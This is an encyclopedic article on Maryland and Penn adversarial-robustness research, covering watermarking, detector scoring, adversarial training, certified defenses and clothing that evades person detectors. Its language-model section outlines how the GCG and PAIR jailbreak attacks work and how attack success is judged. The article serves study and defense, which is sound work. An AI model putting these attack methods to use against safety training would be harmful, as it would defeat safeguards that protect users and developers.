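# University of Maryland and Penn research on watermarking, certified defenses and jailbreak defense

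## The research groups and the terms their work uses

Adversarial robustness is the study of how someone can deliberately alter an input to make a machine learning model fail, and how the model's designers can defend against this. Research groups at the University of Maryland, College Park, and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) have worked on it since the late 2010s. They began with image classifiers, and since 2023 much of their work has been on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Maryland researchers devised a widely used method for hiding a statistical mark in AI-written text, proved opposing theorems on whether anyone can detect such text, and built image classifiers with mathematical guarantees of robustness. Penn researchers developed a theory of robust learning, an early defense against attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training, a benchmark for measuring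 such attempts, and tests on robots that language models control.

### The Maryland groups

Tom Goldstein holds an endowed chair at Maryland and directs its Center for Machine Learning, according to TRAILS, a trustworthy-AI institute funded by the National Science Foundation. Before he worked on language models, he worked on optimization and computer vision, and drew press attention with "invisibility cloaks", clothing that hides its wearer from object-detection software. By March 2023, when Charrington (2023) interviewed him for *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein*, he was working mainly on a watermark for chatbot text.

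Soheil Feizi joined Maryland in 2018, after a doctorate at MIT and a postdoctoral position at Stanford. His group has worked on proving that classifiers will withstand small changes to their inputs, but also on arguing that detectors of AI-made text and images will not remain reliable. He is an associate professor at Maryland and founder and chief scientific officer of RELAI, a startup that works on AI agents, according to AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*.

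Furong Huang, also an associate professor, works on trustworthy machine learning and robotics. She, Dinesh Manocha, a Distinguished University Professor at Maryland, and Amrit Singh Bedi opposed Feizi's group in the dispute over detecting AI text. Bedi has since moved to the University of Central Florida, where he is an assistant professor, and lists only an adjunct post at Maryland, for 2026 to 2029. The three still publish together, and in a 2025 paper they proposed a defense against jailbreaks for models that take images as well as text.

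### The Penn groups

Hamed Hassani and George Pappas both work in Penn's Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering. Hassani is an associate professor there and a visiting researcher at Google. Pappas holds a named chair and works on robotics. Together they supervised Alexander Robey, who co-wrote nearly all the Penn jailbreak work covered in later sections. Robey finished his doctorate in August 2024, then became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a consultant at Gray Swan, a company that develops attack-resistant models. Robey lists both posts as ending in May 2026.

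Eric Wong has been an assistant professor of computer science at Penn since 2022. In a CV hosted by Penn, he claims to have created the first provable defenses against adversarial examples. He wrote his thesis on the subject at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter, who later sat on Robey's thesis committee and supervised Robey's postdoctoral work.

Two other Penn researchers work on telling AI text from human text. Chris Callison-Burch, a computational linguist, has published on the problem since 2020. His profile, *Chris Callison-Burch*, lists a new named chair in artificial intelligence from July 2026. Weijie Su studies the statistics of watermark detection at the Wharton School, Penn's business school, and its profile, *Weijie Su*, now lists him as a full professor. In 2026 he won the COPSS Presidents' Award, one of the highest honors in statistics, for work that also covers data privacy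 and peer review.

### From images to language

Between 2018 and 2022, the groups at both universities concentrated on image classifiers. In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Pappas and Manfred Morari published a method for estimating a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Penn papers from 2020 examined how much ordinary accuracy classifiers lose when they are made robust, and one from 2022 studied classifiers that must withstand most small changes instead of every one. Penn Engineering also lists a 2018 paper on generative models by Hassani of Penn, Feizi of Maryland and two colleagues. In July 2022 a Maryland team that included Goldstein presented a watermark that marked a network's internal parameters, rather than its output, as proof of ownership.

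Goldstein's group released its text watermark in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT became popular. In March, Feizi's group published *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and largely concluded that it can't. According to the abstract on TRAILS's *Soheil Feizi* page, several detectors were not reliable in practice. Penn released SmoothLLM, its jailbreak defense, in October and PAIR, an automated jailbreak attack, at about the same time. JailbreakBench and the attacks on robots followed in 2024. Publication dates can mislead, because SmoothLLM appeared in a journal and PAIR at a conference only in 2025, after JailbreakBench, the benchmark that tests them. In April 2026, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argued in *Beyond alignment* that robots controlled by AI models need safeguards that take account of their surroundings.

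The groups kept using the same terms when they changed research topics. Most of these terms come from the work on images, where they are also easiest to define exactly.

### Attack and defense on images

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a toy classifier takes color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker shifts each number by 8/255, about 3 percent of the range, which a person would hardly notice. The numbers go down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so each shift lowers the total by about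 0.0003. Together, the 3,072 shifts lower it by 0.96 (ignoring pixels that are already fully dark or bright), so the score drops to −0.46 and the output becomes "dog".

A *threat model* states what an attacker knows and may change. The attacker in the example may change each number by at most 8/255 and can read the weights, which makes this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The limits on changes are conventions that vary with the data. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The second limit is more than nine times the first, so a robustness score means little unless the threat model is reported with it.

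*Adversarial training* is the most direct response: make adversarial examples during training and train the model on them. In mathematical terms it is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture and y its correct label, f is the classifier with weights θ, and δ is the attacker's change, no entry of which may exceed ε. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to minimize the average damage. For the toy classifier the inner problem has an exact solution, because the worst attack always lowers a cat picture's score by 0.96. Training must then either raise the scores of cat pictures above 0.96 or shrink the weights, which also reduces the amount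 by which the attacker can lower the score.

Deep networks have no such shortcut. Training software approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training is slow because the software repeats these steps for every batch of pictures. It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Robey put more weight on robustness in two networks of different sizes, both did better on attacked pictures and worse on unaltered ones.

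Adversarial training is an *empirical defense*, meaning the evidence for it is that the attacks people tried have failed. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes a given output. The toy classifier has certificates for some pictures. If a picture of a cat scores 2, no permitted change can bring the score below 1.04, so the output stays "cat" even against attack methods nobody has invented yet. The picture that scored 0.5 gets no certificate. Such proofs are much harder for deep networks. One way to get them is randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer.

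A certificate applies only to the attacks in its threat model. If the attacker rotates the image of the cat by ten degrees, many pixels change by more than 8/255 and the proof no longer applies. Maryland's 2022 watermark for network parameters had a similarly limited guarantee. Goldstein told UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computing, that his team could prove that small changes to the parameters cannot remove the mark. Large changes can remove it, but the university said they would also damage the model.

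Empirical defenses have a different weakness, because they may be tested against the wrong attacks. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense. Suppose an engineer blurs every picture slightly before classifying it and finds that old adversarial examples stop working. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and search for a change that still works after blurring, so the old examples alone are an easy test. For this reason, the abstract of *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports resistance to the ordinary versions of four attacks separately from resistance to adaptive versions of one.

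### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its *logit*. The software then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

*Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The process then repeats with the longer text. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 1 to the second logit makes the first two tokens equally likely, at about 47 percent each, and lowers the third to about 6 percent. A modest addition to a logit can thus make a token more likely without guaranteeing that it is chosen, and Goldstein's text watermark depends on this.

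Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to images, because a pixel can move by 3 percent while a token either changes or stays the same, and a reader can usually see the change. Attackers on language models seldom try to be imperceptible. They add text to a request or rewrite it altogether to get a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The earlier distinctions about how much an attacker knows of the model still apply. GCG, an attack that recurs throughout the Penn work, uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens. It needs white-box access, so Robey could run it directly only on two models with public weights, Vicuna and Llama-2. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and needs only the target's replies.

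The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output. Successes are harder to count for chatbots than for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. A chatbot may agree to a request and then write something useless, or refuse and still give half the answer. The person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded is the *judge*, and its errors affect the reported rate. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed, and the judge recognizes all 30 but also counts a tenth of the 70 failures as successes. The reported rate is then 37 percent. Robey compared six automatic judges on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three expert annotators as the standard.

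### Scoring a detector

Software that detects AI-written text usually gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of AI-written documents that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written documents that it flags. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector on 1,000 essays, 100 written by a language model and 900 by students.

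| Threshold | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Human essays flagged (of 900) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| Strict | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% |

With the lenient threshold, a teacher would accuse 135 students, and a third of them would be innocent, although the false positive rate is only 5 percent. Honest essays outnumber AI essays nine to one, so even a small false positive rate produces many false accusations. With the strict threshold, 9 of the 69 accused students would be innocent, but 40 AI essays would go undetected. A single "success" figure doesn't show this tradeoff. For instance, TRAILS credits Binoculars, a detector from a team that Goldstein led, with "an almost 90% success rate", which is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. Overall accuracy is no better, because software that flagged nothing would be right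 about 900 of these 1,000 essays. In *RAID*, a 2024 benchmark from Callison-Burch's group, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues observed that many detectors are claimed to be at least 99 percent accurate, but very few have been evaluated on a shared test.

*AUROC* measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random AI item a higher score than a random human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The 1,000 essays form 90,000 pairs of one AI essay and one human essay. If the AI essay has the higher score in 85,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95.

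A detector can have an excellent-sounding AUROC of 0.95 and still be useless. For example, a detector might give 45 of 900 human essays the highest scores and rank every AI essay above the other 855. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.95, because each AI essay outscores 95% of the human essays. But a teacher who worked down the list from the top would accuse 45 innocent students before reaching the first AI essay.

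## Maryland's cheap adversarial training and clothing that hides people from detectors

In 2019 Tom Goldstein and his Maryland colleagues reduced the computation needed for the defense known as adversarial training, so that a laboratory with a single workstation could do it. They also attacked object-detection software, printing patterns on posters and sweatshirts to hide people from it.

### The cost of adversarial training

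In ordinary training, each update of a network's weights takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs a *minibatch*, a small group of training pictures, through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

Adversarial training needs more passes because the software also uses gradients to find each small step of the attack. In the standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), after each step the software trims any change that exceeds the limit ε. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, so an attack of K steps followed by a weight update takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10 with the usual seven steps took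 about four days on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, one earlier team had used 53 processors and another had used 128.

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that training software was wasting computation it could reuse. The backward pass for the weights already runs through the whole network, and extending it to the pixels adds almost no computation. The software can then use the gradients from a single backward pass to change the weights to lower the loss and the pixels to raise it.

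This provides only one attack step per pass, which makes a weak attack. The team therefore trained on each minibatch m times in a row, and each repeat added another step to the perturbation (the total change to the picture). To keep the total work constant, they divided the number of times they went through the dataset by m. The final perturbation from one minibatch became the starting point for the next.

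Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures in ten minibatches of 100, and ordinary training goes through the set 80 times.

| Method | Trips through the set | Passes per minibatch on each trip | Total backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 1 | 800 |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 80 | 8 | 6,400 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 10 | 8 | 800 |

One drawback of this saving is that each picture receives 80 attack steps over the whole run instead of 560, and each step is slightly out of date because the software computes it using the weights from before the latest update. Replay can also make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. When the team replayed minibatches without any attack, accuracy dropped sharply for large m, but even at m = 16 it stayed above that of a PGD-trained network.

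### How free training compared

The table gives the Maryland results. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under attack, here a 100-step PGD attack. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
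| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.2% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.3% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free, m = 8 | 62.1% | 25.6% | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 7 steps | 59.9% | 22.5% | 5,157 |
| ImageNet | Free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| ImageNet | PGD, 2 steps | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |

On the two small datasets, free training was about seven times faster and at least as robust. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy for it, 85.9 percent on unaltered images and 46.1 percent under attack. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, it trailed even training with a two-step attack by 4.5 points. A larger network nearly closed that gap but took 2.4 times as long to train, which reduces the time saved to about 30 percent. With a limit of 2/255, free training reached 43 percent robust accuracy in under 50 hours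 on one workstation with four processors. That was probably its most useful result, since few laboratories could train a robust ImageNet model.

Free training did less well in a later comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which trained the same small network with more than 20 methods and no extra data. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.34 percent accuracy under attack after 33 minutes of training, and PGD training reached 44.33 percent after 116 minutes, but free training was ten points worse on unaltered pictures. PGD training reached 50.49 percent with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. The averaged PGD result is probably the fairer one to compare with free training, because Pan and Yao state that they used averaging for all the methods,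 although they list PGD with and without it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, free training reached 13.5 percent, compared with 17.0 for plain PGD and 19.8 for PGD with averaging.

### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

Eric Wong, then at Carnegie Mellon, suspected that replay wasn't the reason free training worked. The older *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one full-size step from the unaltered picture, and researchers had dismissed it as useless for training. Free training also takes full-size steps, but it starts each one from the previous perturbation. So in *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried FGSM from different starting points. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had 0 percent robust accuracy when FGSM started from the unaltered picture, 42 percent when it started from the previous minibatch's perturbation, and 44 percent when it started from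 a random one, or 46 percent with a slightly larger step.

The abstract compares 6 minutes for this method with 10 hours for free training, which exaggerates the difference because Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, less precise arithmetic and a schedule that raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates. When they applied the same techniques to every method, FGSM took 6.3 minutes to reach 45 percent, while free training and seven-step PGD both took about 17.5. Free training was no longer faster than PGD, the method it was meant to replace, because it gained less from the new schedule. On ImageNet, FGSM had a larger lead over free training, reaching 43 percent in 12 hours rather than 52, although free training was 3.5 points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

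FGSM is a weak attack, so the team tested whether networks trained with it were robust or only looked robust. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and networks small enough for a solver to check every permitted change. At a limit of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8 percent of predictions correct for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7 percent for the PGD-trained one.

But the method can fail abruptly through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network keeps resisting the one-step attack used in training while its accuracy against PGD falls to about zero, often within an epoch (one trip through the training set). Wong and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the training attacks. A full step from the unaltered picture changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network learns to withstand those extremes but remains vulnerable to changes in between. A step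 of 2ε from a random start also pushes every pixel to an extreme, and training with it also ended at 0 percent robust accuracy. To prevent this, they ran a short PGD attack on one minibatch after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Two settings that otherwise ended at zero then kept about 39 to 40 percent robust accuracy.

Random starts didn't solve the problem for good. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, the AutoAttack score of Wong's method had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.2 for free training. Free training is weaker than the best newer methods, but its results vary little from run to run.

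In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 minibatches as its robustness collapsed. Between two saves, robust accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73 to 80 percent. Pan then moved in small steps from the running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent along the way, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level, so minimizing it would barely push the weights back.

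Pan's fix resets the weights to their average when robustness drops on held-out images. Added to a method that collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs, it prevented collapse in all four runs and reached 50.45 percent accuracy against AutoAttack, about level with PGD and averaging. It doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts too. Other researchers favor different explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share.

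### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It labels 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71 percent under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 is 42.66 percent. Robustness has improved greatly since 2019, but even the best CIFAR-10 model mislabels about a quarter of attacked pictures in a ten-class problem that ordinary classifiers have almost solved.

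The record also seems to have stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model first, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this threat model, none published after 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting. Much of the earlier gain came from scale. The leading model is very large and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the best methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used a small network and no extra data, reached only about 50 percent. Pan and Yao also warn, citing their own earlier work, that huge synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores. Penn's constrained and probabilistic methods, covered in a later section, change the training problem itself.

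### A pattern that hides people

These scores all apply to an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly. Someone walking past a camera can't do that, but they can wear a sweatshirt with a conspicuous pattern. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a project by Maryland and Facebook AI, tried to use such clothing to hide people from detectors.

Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. A detector assigns an *objectness score* to each of thousands of candidate boxes across a picture, and the score is positive if the box seems to contain an object. Many boxes overlap each person, and the detector keeps only the one with the highest confidence. If an attack suppresses that box, the next best takes its place, so the attacker must suppress them all.

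The team used 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a standard dataset. Their software pasted a rectangular pattern, or patch, over each person, randomly varied its brightness, contrast, angle and position, and adjusted its colors to reduce this loss:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,I}\sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P))+1,\;0\}^2$$

P is the patch, I is a photograph, R is the operation that pastes the patch with random variation θ, and S is the score of box i. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one with −0.5 adds 0.25, and one with −3 adds nothing. The optimization therefore focuses on boxes that could still reveal the person. A small added penalty kept the pattern smooth.

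The researchers attacked two versions of YOLO, a fast detector that finds and labels objects in one stage, and two versions of Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes and then labels them. They measured average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The best score is 100.

| Patch pasted onto people | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) |
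|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |

The grey patch shows how much detection drops from covering the body alone. The pattern trained on YOLOv2 reduced detection far more, even for detectors it wasn't trained on, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the detector in use.

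### From screen to sweatshirt

The researchers next printed ten patches as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations, including controls. The attacks still worked, but less well than on screen, and one Faster R-CNN detector lost little accuracy. A poster of the YOLOv2 pattern worked poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the pattern exploits something specific the detector has learned, rather than working simply because it is busy.

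Finally, they photographed a person in patterned clothing at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. They counted a success when the detector drew no box for the person. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 about half the time and worked poorly against other detectors. This success rate can't be compared directly with average precision, which also falls when a detector breaks one person into several boxes, as often happened with the clothing.

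To find out why physical attacks are weaker, the team made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people with printed patches laid on top, and photographed them. The printouts were faithful copies and involved no real bodies or fabric, but the attacks worked only slightly better than on posters. The team concluded that pixelation, compression and image processing in the camera caused most of the loss. Clothing also folds and stretches, but simulating this during training made the patch worse, probably because the optimization became too difficult.

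Digital tests would have missed some of these results. Pasting a patch into a picture can leave artifacts at the patch's edges that help the attack, so a simulation may overstate how well the attack works. The detectors that are easiest to fool can also differ between posters and clothing. FCOS, a detector the team never trained against, was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the clothing, possibly because patterned shirts look more like the clothes in its training pictures.

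### Adversarial clothing since 2019

Later designs worked much better. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which accounted for wrinkles and body curvature, reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100 percent for people standing still and 77 percent for people moving. *AdvTiles* (2026) describes printed camouflage that evades detection more than 90 percent of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage has almost no effect.

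Clothing can also hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), specially made clothing hid its wearers from YOLOv9, a much newer detector, in 80 percent of indoor and 77 percent of outdoor images. Clothing with a random pattern hid them in 27 and 23 percent, and ordinary clothing in 7 and 8 percent, so the detector missed some people without any attack. Combining visible-light and thermal cameras may not prevent this. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers wearing adversarial clothing evaded several detectors that use both.

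Defenses have also performed poorly. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes tests of one outfit against several defenses, with adaptive attacks on two. The evidence comes from only two wearers, and the paper defines success more loosely than Maryland did, because an attack could count as successful even if the detector drew a box that overlapped the person by less than half.

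## Provable defenses from Soheil Feizi's group

Most of the defenses in the previous section are empirical, but Soheil Feizi's group at Maryland has looked for certificates. Early certification methods analyzed a network's internal calculations, for instance by bounding its Lipschitz constant, and didn't scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing scales to these networks because it needs only their outputs. Feizi's group adapted it to defend against several kinds of attack.

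### Randomized smoothing

Other researchers had already proposed randomized smoothing, but their proofs understated how much protection it gives. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact amount. The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. Software makes many copies of a picture x and adds Gaussian noise to each, drawing a separate random number for every pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy:

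$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the winning class's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. No attack can change the output if the size of its change is below the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Size means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a draw from a bell curve has a 90 percent chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

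Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and 10 percent "dog". Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of that size could alter one pixel value by 64 percent of its range, 100 values by 6.4 percent each, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.2 percent each.

Among all base classifiers that would give "cat" 90 percent of the votes, the proof finds the one that an attack would hurt most. The attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the worst classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to that shift. With this boundary, the share of "cat" votes falls to one half when the shift reaches 0.64. Such a classifier could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

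For a deep network, the software estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues reported *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that are both labeled correctly and certified against attacks of a given size, or radius. On ImageNet it was 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1 and 12 percent at 3. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The classifier with the best result at radius 3 labeled 44 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 67 percent for the best one at 0.5.

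### Deleting pixels instead of adding noise

Gaussian smoothing works well against an attacker who changes many pixels slightly, but one who completely changes a few pixels quickly uses up the ℓ2 budget. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) defend against these sparse attacks by deleting pixels instead of adding noise. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a "null" value that differs from every color. It classifies 10,000 such copies and returns the most common label.

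An altered pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the k survivors. If a picture has d pixels and the attacker alters ρ of them, the chance that at least one altered pixel survives is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

The attack can therefore change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so the label is certified if the winner's share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the best setting kept 45. For an attack on eight pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the winner needs more than 88 percent of the votes. For nine pixels, it needs more than 91 percent.

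Choosing k means balancing accuracy against certificate size. With five pixels per copy, the smoothed classifier labeled 32 percent of MNIST digits correctly. With 100, it labeled nearly 99 percent correctly, but the copies included altered pixels more often, so the certificates were smaller. The table shows the setting that Levine and Feizi found best for each dataset. A median certificate of eight means that at least half of the test pictures keep their correct label however an attacker changes any eight pixels.

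| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

A rival method from the same year replaced pixels with random colors, and its median certificates were four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. Random colors hide which pixels are genuine, a problem null values avoid by marking the deleted pixels. Under the simplifying assumption that all possible images are equally likely, Levine and Feizi calculated that an ablated ImageNet-sized image holds more than twice as much information about the original as a randomly colored one.

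They also attacked their MNIST classifier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defense. It was a black-box attack tested on only 275 digits. A stronger attack might need fewer pixels, but the proof shows that the median must be more than eight.

### Certificates against patches

Scattered deletion is a poor defense against patches like the ones on Maryland's sweatshirts. A 5-by-5 patch on an MNIST digit alters 25 pixels, and with 45 pixels kept, Δ rises to about 0.78. To certify the prediction, the winning class would need 128 percent of the votes, which is impossible.

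Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, defended against patches by classifying bands of adjacent columns, each with the rest of the image deleted, and taking a vote. Most bands miss the patch. Suppose an image is 32 columns wide and each band is 4 wide. One band starts at each column, wrapping around the right edge if necessary, so there are 32 votes. A patch 5 columns wide overlaps any band that starts in one of those 5 columns or in the 3 columns before them, which makes 8 bands. At worst, the attacker switches 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16.

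The winner must therefore lead by more than 16. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, the worst attack leaves 17 to 15 and the label stands. At 23 to 9, the attack could produce 15 to 17. A lead of exactly 16 allows a tie, which the software settles in favor of the class with the lower number. For bands of width s and a patch of width m, the general condition is

$$n_c \;\ge\; \max_{c'\neq c}\big[n_{c'}+\mathbf 1_{c>c'}\big]+2(m+s-1)$$

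where n_c is the number of votes for class c, and the term in bold adds one vote when the tie rule would favor the rival.

Because there are only 32 bands, the software can classify all of them instead of a random sample, which is why the method's usual name includes "derandomized". This makes the certificate certain rather than highly probable, and a CIFAR-10 picture takes 32 passes through the network instead of at least 10,000. Removing the sampling error raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation pictures from 50 to 57 percent. Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22 to 53 percent, probably because many bands of a digit picture are blank.

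The table compares band smoothing with the first certified patch defense, from a team that included Tom Goldstein. That defense calculated the range of values each part of the network could take under attack. Figures in brackets are accuracies on unaltered images.

| Dataset and patch | Earlier defense, certified accuracy | Band smoothing, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
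| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) |

The CIFAR-10 result was a large advance, but the patch covers only 2.4 percent of the picture, a much smaller share than a patterned sweatshirt covers of its wearer. The certificates also apply to classifiers, not to the object detectors that the sweatshirts targeted. They don't protect against small changes to every pixel either. Such changes reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy somewhat more than an ordinary network's.

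Later researchers kept the voting scheme but changed the network. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) combined the scheme with vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of small tiles. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this significantly improved the certificates and reduced computation with little loss of ordinary accuracy. A rival method, PatchGuard, gives higher guarantees for the patch size it is configured for, but *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* notes that it guarantees nothing against even slightly larger patches.

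### Voting against poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter the pictures a classifier receives may still be able to tamper with its training pictures, which is called *data poisoning*. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) extends the vote-counting argument to this attack. The method divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes their vote.

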